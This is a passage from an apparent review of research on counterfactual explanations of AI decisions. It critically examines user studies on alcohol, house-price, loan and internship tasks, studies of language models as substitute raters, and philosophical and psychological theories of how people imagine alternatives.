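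The 127 participants predicted whether an app would classify people as over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used three numerical features (units of alcohol, body weight and time spent drinking) and two categories (gender and a full or empty stomach). In a training phase of 40 cases, participants made a prediction for each case, then saw the right answer and a text that depended on their group. For example, the counterfactual group read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. The causal group read that he was over the limit because he drank four units, and the control group read only that he was over it. In the test phase, participants made predictions for another 40 cases without seeing answers or explanations.

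Accuracy was low throughout. The counterfactual group got 63.6% right, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only the gap between the counterfactual and control groups was significant, and it was about as large in training as in the test. Participants were more accurate about categories than about numbers, and they improved only on categories from training to test.

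The results do not support the conclusion that counterfactuals should change categories where possible, because the advantage of categories did not depend significantly on which text people had read. Participants seem to have improved simply by gaining experience of the cases, as Warren and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that accuracy fell as the number of values a feature took increased. Gender and stomach had two values each, weight had 36 and drinking time had 60. The number of values may therefore matter more than whether the feature is a category.

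The way they selected the cases is another reason for caution. In every case about a feature, changing that feature had to reverse the app's decision. The app's standard formula gives women a higher alcohol level than men for the same drinks and weight, so in every case about gender, a man had to be under the limit and a woman over it. Participants could therefore answer correctly from the person's gender alone, and in the cases about the stomach, from its state alone. They couldn't do this with weight, because someone weighing 75 kilograms could be on either side of the limit. Participants could have improved on the categories by noticing this pattern, so their improvement may reflect how the cases were chosen rather than how people understand categories.

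The ratings followed a different pattern from the prediction scores. Out of a maximum of 40 for satisfaction, counterfactuals averaged 27.8, plain descriptions 25.9 and causal explanations 22.8, and trust ratings had the same order. People were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, though they did not predict significantly better with them. Compared with plain descriptions, counterfactuals significantly improved accuracy but not satisfaction.

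### Ranges instead of single points

A counterfactual can also give a range of values, such as the incomes with which an application would succeed. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared ranges with single points in a task about Dutch house prices. They assigned each of 236 people to see no explanation, scores for each feature's importance, the closest counterfactual point, or a range. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less.

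In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's valuation with its explanation and estimated the true price. People who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw single points did not. The estimated improvement was 0.164 for ranges and 0.123 for points on a standardized scale. The result for ranges was just inside the usual 0.05 threshold and the result for points was just outside it (p = 0.079), which is not evidence that the two differ. Röber and colleagues also report that the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, although their abstract concludes that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations.

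The next 20 trials tested understanding of the model more directly by asking participants to predict its valuation before seeing it. None of the explanations helped. In the last set of trials, participants could estimate the price themselves or leave it to the model. The group that had seen ranges chose the model more often than the control group, but only when it could see all the features of the house. Röber and colleagues treat this as a sign of trust. Choosing the model was often sensible, because participants tended to make larger errors on their own.

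*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger case for ranges, which it compares directly with points. Its 252 participants saw rejected loan applications with explanations and answered 12 questions about which change would get the application approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature had the least room to change after an approval. People with ranges averaged 9.2 correct answers and people with points 5.5. Those with ranges also reported better understanding, more satisfaction and more trust. Whether the explanation was a table, text or a picture made no significant difference to understanding.

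The explanations stayed on the screen during the questions, so the experiment measured how well people could use an explanation rather than what they had learned from it. Ranges also contain more of the information needed to answer the questions. In one example, the point explanation gave an applicant income of $854, while the range ran from $412 to $1,013. Someone shown the range can check whether a new application at $950 falls inside it, while someone shown only the point has to guess.

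Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 described relying on some idea of closeness when they guessed, so an application similar to the suggested one seemed likely to succeed. This exposes a weakness of minimal edits, because the closest counterfactual lies right by the decision boundary, and a small deviation in the wrong direction leads to another rejection. A range that is valid throughout has to extend beyond the boundary, so most of its values are larger changes than the minimum, but it shows people how much they can vary their application and still be accepted.

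Another way to provide this information is to show several counterfactuals at once, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues in which showing several counterfactuals improved both measured and self-reported understanding, compared with showing one.

### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | What varied | Prior knowledge | People | Performance | Satisfaction or trust |
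|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhl and colleagues, feeding game | Size of edit, presence in the data | None | 74 | Closest edits better late in the game | No difference |
| Goyal and colleagues | Counterfactual regions, heat maps or nothing | Not reported | 26 | No significant difference | Not reported |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | How often parts matched | None shown beforehand | 25 | Matching parts better, no significance test | Not reported |
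| Cai and colleagues | Typical or contrasting drawings | Everyday objects | 1,150 | Not tested | Typical drawings better |
| Warren and colleagues | Type of explanation, type of feature | Everyday ideas about alcohol | 127 | Counterfactuals better than descriptions | Counterfactuals better than causes |
| Röber and colleagues | Points, ranges, importance scores or nothing | Some had recently looked for a house | 236 | Ranges better than nothing | Ranges increased reliance |
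| VanNostrand and colleagues | Points or ranges | Everyday ideas about loans | 252 | Ranges better | Ranges better |

None of these experiments compared minimal pixel edits with edits to named parts. In the feeding game, every edit was in meaningful units, and small edits worked better than larger ones. In the bird experiments, the edits were all about the same size, and matching parts worked better than mismatched ones. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments varied different things. A learner might do best with an edit that changes one meaningful thing and nothing else, but that idea combines results from two very different tasks.

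How well a result generalizes depends on the variety of tasks as well as the number of people. Vandenhende and colleagues had just 25 workers but used 155 pairs of species, so their result is unlikely to depend on one unusual species. The feeding game had three times as many players but only one hidden rule. The closest edits might have been less helpful under another rule, such as one in which two plants always had to change together.

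Prior knowledge can also help or hinder an explanation. VanNostrand and colleagues deliberately included some changes that contradict common sense about loans, and told participants not to rely on their assumptions. Players in the alien feeding game had no assumptions to set aside. Someone who already knows what a typical borrower looks like might benefit from a realistic counterfactual in a way that these players could not, so Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusions to novices.

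Satisfaction was a poor guide to performance in two of the three experiments that measured both. In the feeding game, the groups performed differently but were equally satisfied. Warren and colleagues' participants preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations but did not predict significantly better with them. In the third experiment, by VanNostrand and colleagues, people who felt that they understood also tended to score higher. They could look at the explanation while answering, so they may have noticed whether it contained what they needed.

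## What people say they prefer: ratings and choices

In the learning experiments, people's satisfaction with an explanation was a poor measure of how much it had helped them. Satisfaction still matters for recourse, because an applicant who finds a lender's advice absurd is unlikely to follow it. Algorithms that look for the smallest change assume people would rather make a small change than a large one. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking people to rate explanations, or to choose between a closer counterfactual and a more distant one.

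Nearly all of these studies use tabular data, mostly about loans, income or health, so they can show whether people want small, few or feasible changes, but not whether people prefer changes to objects over changes to pixels. The image studies described earlier that collected preferences or opinions did not compare named edits with faint ones either.

### Which qualities go with satisfaction

For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich and colleagues wrote 30 short scenarios and asked 206 people to rate all of them on eight questions. They based the scenarios on the output of counterfactual algorithms and altered some of it so that the scenarios would range from good to bad. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education who works 20 hours a week would have to get a bachelor's degree to earn more than the average. In others, people would have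 to change their age or lower their level of education.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) then examined how well seven of the ratings predict the eighth, overall satisfaction. They used linear regression, which gives each quality a coefficient, the number of points predicted satisfaction rises when that rating goes up by one point and the other six stay the same. Most ratings ran from 1 to 6, but complexity ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex).

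| Quality | What people judged | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether the changes would bring about the desired outcome | 0.36 |
| Feasibility | Whether the changes are practical and realistic | 0.36 |
| Completeness | Whether the explanation is sufficient | 0.17 |
| Complexity | Whether it is too simple or too complex | 0.08 |
| Consistency | Whether its parts fit together | 0.07 |
| Fairness | Whether it avoids bias and sensitive features | 0.02 |
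| Understandability | Whether they understood the wording | −0.07 |

If someone rates a scenario 5 for feasibility instead of 2, and everything else stays the same, their predicted satisfaction is about 1.1 points higher. Together the seven ratings explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and 72% in scenarios not used to fit the regression. Without feasibility and trust, the share fell to 58%, and completeness became the strongest predictor.

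The result for trust is less informative than it looks, because the statements used to measure trust and overall satisfaction were almost the same. The satisfaction statement was "This scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", and the trust statement was about whether the suggested changes would lead to the desired outcome. The satisfaction wording also leads people to judge the explanation as advice, so it's natural that feasibility counts for a lot. Someone checking a model for bias may not care whether the change is practical, and these ratings don't cover that case.

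The same people also gave all eight ratings for each scenario, one after another, so a good first impression could have raised every score. Domnich and colleagues conclude from the strong overlap between the ratings that people form a general sense of whether an explanation is good. The coefficients therefore describe which ratings go together, not what would happen if a designer made an explanation more feasible and changed nothing else. For example, the small negative coefficient for understandability doesn't show that people dislike clear wording.

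Domnich and colleagues also report that people with experience in machine learning or medicine rated the scenarios differently. They grouped participants by their ratings and compared the groups on six background questions. The p-values were 0.030 for machine learning experience and 0.016 for medical experience. The usual correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0083, so neither difference would remain statistically significant.

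An earlier study fits the emphasis on realism. According to *Towards Unifying Evaluation*, Förster and colleagues (2021) had 46 people assess how realistic and typical counterfactual explanations were. Domnich and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people are more satisfied with coherent explanations. In their own data, Domnich and colleagues found that consistency added little once they accounted for feasibility and trust, but it was the second-strongest predictor when they left those two out. People may like coherent explanations largely because they find them easier to believe.

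### Whether people want more than one change

On average, people rated the complexity of the 30 scenarios at −0.26, slightly on the simple side. The researchers had deliberately included scenarios that were too simple and others that were too complex, varying their length and the number of recommendations. The average doesn't show that people find explanations too sparse, because it depends on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers wrote, and a different set could have been rated slightly too complex.

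Domnich and colleagues found that complexity was nearly independent of the other qualities. In a factor analysis, which reduces many ratings to a few underlying dimensions, complexity had a loading of 0.03 on the main dimension, compared with 0.78 for feasibility. They suggest that designers can add detail without making people less satisfied.

A scale with its best value in the middle can produce this result even if complexity matters a great deal. If five explanations have complexity ratings of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and satisfaction ratings of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, the correlation is exactly zero, even though complexity predicts satisfaction perfectly. The real data were similar, with high satisfaction clustered near the middle of the complexity scale and low satisfaction more common at both ends. A better analysis would have used the distance from the middle. The evidence suggests that people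 dislike both too little and too much detail, so it does not give designers a reason to add more.

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues varied the number of features more directly in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024). Their 280 participants rated explanations of a credit-risk model, each mentioning one, two or three features. Each group saw either counterfactuals, lists of the most important features, or more complicated "even if" explanations. Across the three types, participants judged the detail sufficient in about 35% of responses to one-feature explanations, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. They found explanations with two features slightly more understandable than those with three, and clearly more understandable than those with one.

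For counterfactuals alone, understandability hardly changed with the number of features. The apparent "sweet spot" at two features comes from combining the three types of explanation, since plain lists became easier to understand with more features and "even if" explanations became harder. The percentages are also hard to reconcile, because explanations with two or three features scored above 80% for understandability, but the best combinations of type and length reached only about 75%.

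People can want more detail without wanting a larger edit. An applicant might like to hear about three features that affected the decision and still prefer to change only one of them. Each extra feature in a counterfactual adds both information and another thing to do, and asking people how much detail they want measures only their preference for information.

### Choosing between two plans

Ratings don't show which qualities people would give up to get others. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury and colleagues showed 20 crowd workers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two alternative plans for getting the loan, and asked them to pick the more acceptable plan. The workers picked the closer plan in 63.81% of cases and the one that changed fewer features in 69.51%. Random guessing would have given 50% for each.

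Choudhury and colleagues treat these figures as a failure of proximity and sparsity, but both are above chance, so they could as easily be evidence of a moderate preference for smaller changes. The pairs were also unusual, because the researchers included a pair only if one plan was closer by plain distance and the other was closer when features were weighted by how hard the researchers thought they would be to change. The 64% who favored plain distance and the 36% who favored weighted distance are therefore one result reported twice. It shows that the workers often disagreed with the researchers' weights, but not how often people would choose the closer of two ordinary plans.

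The plain distance is the Manhattan distance with each change divided by the range of its feature. The weighted version adds a weight *w* for each feature *i*:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\mathrm{Range}_i}$$

In the study's invented loan data, incomes ran from $10,000 to $500,000, credit scores from 300 to 850, and loans from $1,000 to $50,000. If the features aren't weighted, a raise of $49,000, a credit score 55 points higher and a loan $4,900 smaller each count as a distance of 0.1. Few people would regard a raise larger than the median salary as equivalent to borrowing $4,900 less, so it's perhaps surprising that people preferred the closer plan as often as they did.

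The workers also disagreed about how hard each feature was to change, so no single set of weights could suit all of them. One ranked the loan amount easiest of the five features to change and education hardest, while another ranked the loan amount hardest and thought education was easier to change than income.

Choudhury and colleagues therefore estimated weights for each person in a second study, which 41 people completed. Each took part in two interviews of about an hour. In the first, they chose between 25 pairs of plans, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices. This model gives every feature *i* a strength β*ᵢ*, which is higher the more readily the person opts to change that feature:

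$$P(\text{change } i \text{ rather than } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

For example, if the strength of the loan amount is 1.1 higher than that of education, the person should choose to change the loan amount about 75% of the time. The weight of a feature is −β*ᵢ*, so features that the person avoids changing count for more. The choices determine only the differences between strengths, so someone also has to set the zero point. If that left a weight negative, a bigger change to the feature would count as a shorter distance.

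In the second interview, each participant saw up to 15 new pairs of plans. In each pair, one plan was the smaller change by plain distance and the other was the smaller change by the participant's own weighted distance. Participants chose the latter 80.2% of the time, and only two of the 41 mostly chose the former. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the weights came from earlier choices about different pairs. People preferred the smaller change when its size was measured by what they personally found hard.

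### Limits on what people will accept

In the second interview, the interviewer also looked for limits to these preferences. If a participant preferred raising their income from $5,000 to $5,500 a month over borrowing less, the interviewer raised the target to $6,000, then $6,500, and so on, until they switched to the other plan or rejected both. Every participant had a limit for the features tested this way. One would not consider a credit score above 780, because it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not manage a raise of more than 20% without changing jobs.

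An interviewer who keeps asking people to accept larger changes will eventually reach a limit, so the useful findings are where the limits lie and that they differ between people. A counterfactual whose changes are small on average can still be useless to someone if it takes one feature past that person's limit.

Choudhury and colleagues also expected people to like round numbers. They showed the same plan with a precise target, such as $5,257.29, and with a round one, such as $5,500. Participants chose each about half the time, so they evidently didn't care about roundness. But they also didn't insist on the smallest change, since the round target in this example requires another $243.

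From these results, Choudhury and colleagues built a two-stage model of how people choose. A person first discards any plan that exceeds their limit on some feature, then picks the remaining plan with the smallest personally weighted distance. Suppose one plan raises the credit score by 110 points and the other cuts the loan by $14,700, with unweighted distances of 0.2 and 0.3. For someone whose weights are 3 for the credit score and 1 for the loan, the weighted distances are 0.6 and 0.3, so the model predicts that they will cut the loan. If they asked for $50,000 and need at least $40,000, they discard that plan in the first stage and the model predicts that they will raise their credit score.

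The paper reports that this model predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy, where chance is 50%. That is 27 correct predictions out of 32, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. Only these 32 of the 369 cases had both plans within the participant's limits. The first stage has nothing to discard in such cases, so the test covers only the second stage, which had already scored 80.2% on its own. Choudhury and colleagues compare the 84% with the 63% for plain distance in the pilot study, but the two figures come from different people choosing between different plans. They acknowledge that the model may fit its own data too closely, because they designed it after seeing the same interviews.

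### Accepting a refusal and acting on the advice

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) asked Japanese participants to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan, in a scenario tailored to each person. Each participant rated five plans for getting the loan, two that changed few features and three that were random. Choudhury and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the cost of a change does not reliably predict whether people will accept it. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, describe its main finding as a moderate correlation between distance and people's willingness to act.

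These accounts may both be right, because participants rated both whether they accepted the refusal and whether they would carry out the plan. Comments that Kenny and colleagues reproduce from the study suggest that a small change can lower the first rating and raise the second. A participant who wrote "Almost same" about a plan rated their acceptance of the refusal 1 out of 7, and another who wrote "That's it?" rated it 2. Someone whose plan involved a very different career rated it 7. For willingness to act, people gave high ratings to plans they thought they could start right away, and a 1 to a plan with too many requirements.

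The researchers picked only 13 such comments as illustrations, so the comments can't establish how common either reaction is. But both reactions are plausible. If $200 more in income would have secured the loan, the applicant has an easy task and a good reason to think the lender was being petty. A minimal edit may be both the best advice and the explanation most likely to provoke a complaint. Giving people grounds to contest a decision was one of the original aims of counterfactual explanations, though a lender might regard complaints as a drawback.

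### Advice that people prefer but that serves them less well

Even someone's own weights and limits leave out circumstances that the algorithm has no information about. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), tested what happens when such a circumstance is an obstacle. Participants played career counselors to students who had failed to get an internship. Each résumé showed zero to five stars in four skills, and a course added one star. The participants picked up to four courses so that the student could reapply successfully and as soon as possible, since a delay might mean eviction. They earned a bonus for successful plans, and a larger one if the plan was faster.

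In the first experiment, the hiring manager gave either a counterfactual, which was the closest résumé the model would have accepted, or a ranked list of the three most important skills. With some course schedules, students could follow the counterfactual in two semesters. With others, the recommended courses took three semesters, although one other successful combination took only two. A later experiment gave students two counterfactuals instead of one.

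| Feedback | Successful plans | Semesters when the schedule fit | Semesters when it conflicted | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| Ranked skills | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| Ranked skills, later experiment | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

Participants who saw a single counterfactual were not significantly more likely to make a successful plan than those who saw the ranked skills, and when the counterfactual conflicted with the schedule, their successful plans took almost half a semester longer. Most of them took the courses it recommended, while those who saw the ranking more often skipped an important skill that was only available late and made up for it with others. Showing two counterfactuals raised the success rate, but the plans took just as long when neither fit the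 schedule. When one did fit, people usually found it, and their plans were shorter than those made with the ranking, at 2.13 semesters against 2.34.

About three quarters of the participants nevertheless preferred counterfactuals in both experiments, mostly because the advice was specific and made choosing courses easier. In the feeding game, ratings did not reflect a difference in performance, whereas here people preferred the format that did worse whenever the schedule interfered. The preference question may have encouraged this, because it showed the two kinds of feedback without the schedule that put counterfactuals at a disadvantage.

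Upadhyay and colleagues built the conflict into the schedules, so their experiments show that counterfactuals can slow people down, but not how often this happens. They also compared formats rather than edits of different sizes. Still, their results show that which change is smallest depends on how change is measured. The counterfactual was the accepted résumé that differed by the fewest stars, but it sometimes took the most semesters to reach, so a larger change in stars could have taken the student less time.

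### Whether computed scores can predict the ratings

The 2026 comparison by Liedeker and colleagues of seven computed scores with people's ratings also provides evidence about the size of edits. The researchers averaged five ratings for each explanation into one quality score: the accuracy of the model's prediction, and the explanation's understandability, plausibility, detail and ability to satisfy. Across all 85 explanations, only one computed score correlated significantly with this average. It is called the trust score, though it has nothing to do with people's trust:

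$$\text{trust score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{new}}}$$

Here *d*_new is the average distance from the altered input to the three nearest training examples of its new class, and *d*_other is the same distance for the nearest other class. An altered input at an average distance of 2 from its new class and 6 from the nearest other class has a score of 3. The trust score therefore measures computed plausibility. Its correlation with the quality ratings was 0.31, so it accounts for about 9% of their variation. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

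The direction of the 0.31 correlation is unclear. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number is a good rating. Liedeker and colleagues interpret their correlations as if high numbers were good, but they don't mention reversing the answers, and the averages in the paper look unreversed. Understandability has the lowest average of the five, 1.87, which on the original scale means that most people found the explanations understandable, as they had in the team's 2024 study. If the answers had been reversed, it would mean that most people did not, and that understandability was the explanations' worst quality.

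If the correlations code the ratings the same way as the averages, people gave worse ratings to explanations with higher trust scores, and every direction the paper reports has to be reversed. The team may instead have reversed the ratings for the correlations only. Until they clarify this, we can't tell from the paper whether people like what the trust score measures.

The same problem affects sparsity and proximity. For explanations about mushrooms, the number of changed features and the distance both correlated negatively with ratings of detail, satisfaction and overall quality. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes, which follows if high ratings are good. If low ratings are good, people wanted more and larger changes, which would agree with the 2024 finding that explanations with more features seemed more detailed. For obesity, most correlations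 between scores and ratings were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. Whichever way the rating scale runs, people's preferences for one dataset did not carry over to the others.

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether several scores together predict ratings better than any one alone, trying all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of predictive model. On average, four of the five kinds predicted the ratings of unseen explanations worse than guessing the mean rating every time, and the fifth often failed to reach a solution. Their best example, a combination of three scores, explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. But that was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations, and the average for the same kind of model was 7%.

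Two features of the study may make the scores look worse than they are. First, raters often disagreed, and even their averaged ratings were only modestly reliable. If half of the variation in the averages were noise, even a perfect score would correlate with them at about 0.71 at most. Second, all 85 explanations came from one algorithm, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, and a score that fails to rank one algorithm's output might still separate good algorithms from bad ones. The study still undermines the common practice of treating a small difference in a computed score as an improvement that users would notice.

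### Language models in place of human raters

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find practical or absurd, so they might predict ratings better than a distance measure can. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* tested this by sorting the average ratings of the 30 scenarios into low, medium and high and using models to predict the category. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. GPT-4 was the most accurate model without training on the ratings, at 63%. Two versions of the open model Llama reached 85% after training on some of the ratings.

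The 85% comes from a lenient test, in which a model could have seen how people rated the same scenario on other questions. Seeing those ratings can help it considerably, because people's ratings of a scenario tend to rise and fall together. In a stricter test on six scenarios that the models had never seen, the best overall accuracy was 81%. The best model was right 88% of the time about satisfaction, but only 67% about feasibility and 50% about trust, the two qualities that best predicted people's satisfaction. Training had made no difference to accuracy on trust. The perfect score for understandability means little, because no scenario had a low average for it.

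Averages also hide differences between people. When the researchers trained a model separately on each of four participants' answers, it reached about 90% accuracy for three and 66% for the fourth. A language model meant to replace Choudhury and colleagues' interviews would need to capture these differences.

Kenny and colleagues tested 14 newer models, which accept images as well as text, on adapted versions of five earlier studies to check whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. In a version of Warren and colleagues' experiment, eight of the 14 models did best with counterfactuals, second best with causal explanations and worst with neither, as people had. A random order would match one time in six. The order among people was itself uncertain, because only the difference between the best and worst conditions was significant.

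To study recourse, Kenny and colleagues adapted Tominaga and colleagues' loan study. They generated 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants in a German credit dataset and had each model rate its willingness to carry out each one from 1 to 7. All 14 models tended to rate closer plans higher, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.76.

This shows that the models favor smaller changes, but it doesn't show that they judge plans as people do. The original materials were unavailable, so the plans were new and had no human ratings. The correlation instead compares each model's ratings with the distances. A formula that only ranked the plans by distance would score a perfect 1, yet the human studies suggest that it would predict people's preferences poorly. A model with a higher correlation is therefore not necessarily a better substitute for people, and could be a worse one.

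The models' written reasons are more informative. Kenny and colleagues had another language model label 420 of them with themes from comments by Tominaga and colleagues' participants. In 10 of the 14 models, calling a plan easy to carry out was clearly associated with greater willingness to do so, and in 11, complaints about disproportionate effort were associated with less. Complaints that a change was too small to justify the refusal were associated with lower ratings of the explanation in most models, but clearly so in only four.

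## Why people may depart from the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues took the ideal of the smallest change from the philosophical idea of the closest possible world. But the best-known account of closeness gives little support for measuring it in pixels. Psychologists have also found that when people imagine how things might have gone differently, they do not simply look for the smallest change.

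### The closest possible world

Lewis (1979) proposes in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some possible world with both A and C is more similar to ours, overall, than any world with A but without C. For example, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true because the most similar worlds with tailless kangaroos still have our gravity, and the kangaroos there topple over.

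Lewis describes overall similarity as the combined result of many similarities and differences, and he does not fix their weights because they vary with context. For example, it can be right to say in one conversation that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had commanded in the Korean War, and in another that he would have used catapults. Some resemblances have no weight at all. The ratio of vowels to consonants, for instance, does not affect how similar Wittgenstein's philosophical writings are to Heidegger's.

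A count of differences can even give the wrong answer. Suppose President Nixon had pressed the button that launches America's nuclear missiles. It seems true that a nuclear war would have followed. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that a world in which some small fault stops the signal would be much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied that the similarity behind counterfactuals is not the one people use when they compare two worlds offhand. He ranked four considerations:

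1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time in which the facts match exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance.

Both worlds match ours exactly until a tiny violation of the laws of nature makes Nixon press the button. In one, war follows. In the other, a second violation stops the signal, but that world still resembles ours only approximately afterward, because Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and his hands are shaking. The world with the war is therefore closer to ours. Preferring exact matches to approximate ones is more like preferring sparse edits to faint changes spread across a whole image, though Lewis was ranking the histories of worlds, not images.

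He also started from counterfactuals that people accept and looked for a similarity relation that would make them true. Designers of algorithms work in the opposite direction, choosing a distance and accepting whatever counterfactual it selects. Choudhury and colleagues came closer to his procedure by estimating each person's weights from their choices between loan plans.

A deeper problem is that the analysis determines what else would be true under a given supposition, but does not choose between suppositions. "If the doodle had had rotor blades, the program would have labeled it a helicopter" may be just as true as the same sentence about slightly darker pixels. An algorithm that looks for an explanation starts from a different label and searches for an input that would have led to it. Lewis calls this kind of inference, from a changed effect to a changed cause, back-tracking. He allows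 it in special contexts but excludes it from the usual way of judging counterfactuals. By his usual standard, if the program had labeled the doodle a helicopter, the doodle would have been the same and something in the computer would have misfired.

Michael Morreau, in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010), doubts that similarities in different respects can be combined at all. One of his arguments concerns the rule that whatever is more similar in most respects is more similar overall. Imagine three edits of a drawing, A, B and C, ranked by how well each preserves the original:

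| Respect | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | A | B | C |
| Shading | B | C | A |
| Position | C | A | B |

Edit A is closer to the original than B in two of three respects, B is closer than C in two, and C is closer than A in two, so counting respects does not identify a closest edit. A numerical distance avoids this cycle, but only because someone has decided how much a change in shading counts relative to a change in outline. Morreau argues that, in general, there is no such exchange rate between respects.

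### Which facts people change

Miller (2017) urged explainable AI researchers to start from how people explain things to each other. Much of the relevant psychology concerns what people change when they think "if only". In a story that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in 1982, a man dies in a car crash on his way home from work. In one version he has taken an unusual route, and in the other he has left at an unusual time. Readers who imagined how he might have survived tended to change whatever was unusual in their version back to normal. Few thought of a much smaller change that would also have saved him, such as having him reach the crossing a few seconds later.

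Kahneman and Dale Miller developed this into a general theory in 1986. They proposed that an event brings to mind its own normal alternatives, and that some facts are easier to change in imagination than others. According to a summary by Kuhl and colleagues, people tend to change events that are exceptional, recent or under someone's control. Ruth Byrne's *The Rational Imagination* discusses an example of recency in which two people each toss a coin and win a prize only if the coins match. When the coins don't match, most people imagine the second toss coming out differently, although changing the first would work equally well and be no larger a change.

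These tendencies apply unevenly to explanations of a model's decisions. Control matters for loans, where people gave high ratings to advice that they thought someone could follow. Only exceptionality applies directly to photographs, because a photograph has no most recent part and need not show anything that someone chose. Delaney and colleagues connected their participants' drawings with another of Byrne's findings, the tendency to add. No standard pixel distance predicts this tendency, because turning a white pixel black is as large a change as turning a black one white.

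People still take closeness into account. Kuhl and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged an imagined alternative more plausible the more similar it seemed to what had happened. This perceived similarity depends on what people notice and consider normal.

### Keeping some facts and redrawing others

Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (2015), express this mixture of closeness and normality as a formula. When someone imagines an alternative, each background fact either keeps its actual value, with probability *s*, or takes a new value drawn at random from what is usual:

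$$P(U'_i \mid U_i) = s\,\delta(U_i) + (1-s)\,P_i(U'_i)$$

*Uᵢ* is a background fact in the real world, and *U′ᵢ* is the same fact in the imagined one. δ is a distribution with all its probability on the actual value, and *Pᵢ* is how common each value normally is. Everything else in the imagined world follows from the background facts by cause and effect.

Suppose *s* is 0.7, so the person redraws a fact with probability 0.3, and suppose the fact has its normal value 90% of the time. An unusual value becomes normal with probability 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, and a normal value becomes unusual with probability 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03. The unusual value is nine times as likely to change, and this ratio is the same for any *s* below 1. The man's odd route home is therefore much more likely to change than the ordinary facts around it.

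The formula also produces unnecessary changes. If a situation contains 20 independent normal facts, each with a 3% chance of changing, at least one will change in 46% of imagined alternatives (1 − 0.97²⁰). People could therefore imagine larger changes than necessary without preferring large ones.

One of Lucas and Kemp's examples shows how this differs from a theory of minimal change. A smoke alarm sounds if someone cooks bacon or burns toast. People cook bacon on 90% of days and burn toast on 30%, but today neither happened and the alarm was silent. If it had sounded, would someone have cooked bacon, burned toast or done both? A rival theory by the psychologist Lance Rips includes only worlds with no unnecessary changes, so it allows bacon or toast but not both. With *s* at 0.53, the value that best fitted Lucas and Kemp's data, their formula gives 72% for bacon alone, 16% for toast alone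 and 12% for both. It gives more probability to possibilities that are both close to today and common in general. The alarm question is a back-tracking one, like that of an algorithm that starts from a different label.

Philosophers had already raised related doubts about minimality. Lucas and Kemp repeat an example of a man with four siblings who considers what would be true if he had more. A rule of minimal change implies that he would have exactly five, but he could also reasonably think of six or seven. *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* argues that when a supposition could come true in several ways, people prefer those that are more likely given what they know about causes.

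Lucas and Kemp tested the formula on six experiments of their own and four by Rips, and it fitted people's judgments better than the alternatives. But they gave participants the causes, the probabilities and the supposition, and asked what else would have been different. Participants didn't choose what to change or edit pictures. Someone also has to specify the facts before the formula can be applied. Redrawing each pixel of a doodle independently would produce scattered specks, whereas redrawing the fact "has rotor blades" could produce a helicopter. The formula may explain which units people change and how many, but not why they think in those units.

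Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas extended the idea to judgments about causes in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (2023). They propose that people imagine alternatives that are both likely and similar to what happened, and treat a factor as the cause if it correlates strongly with the outcome across those alternatives. Suppose a fire needs a struck match and oxygen, a match is struck 10% of the time, and oxygen is present 99% of the time. With *s* at 0.7, the correlation with the fire is 0.99 for the match and 0.09 for the oxygen, because the match is often missing from the imagined alternatives and the oxygen rarely is. So people say that the match caused the fire, even though removing the oxygen would also have prevented it.

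### People may not see small changes

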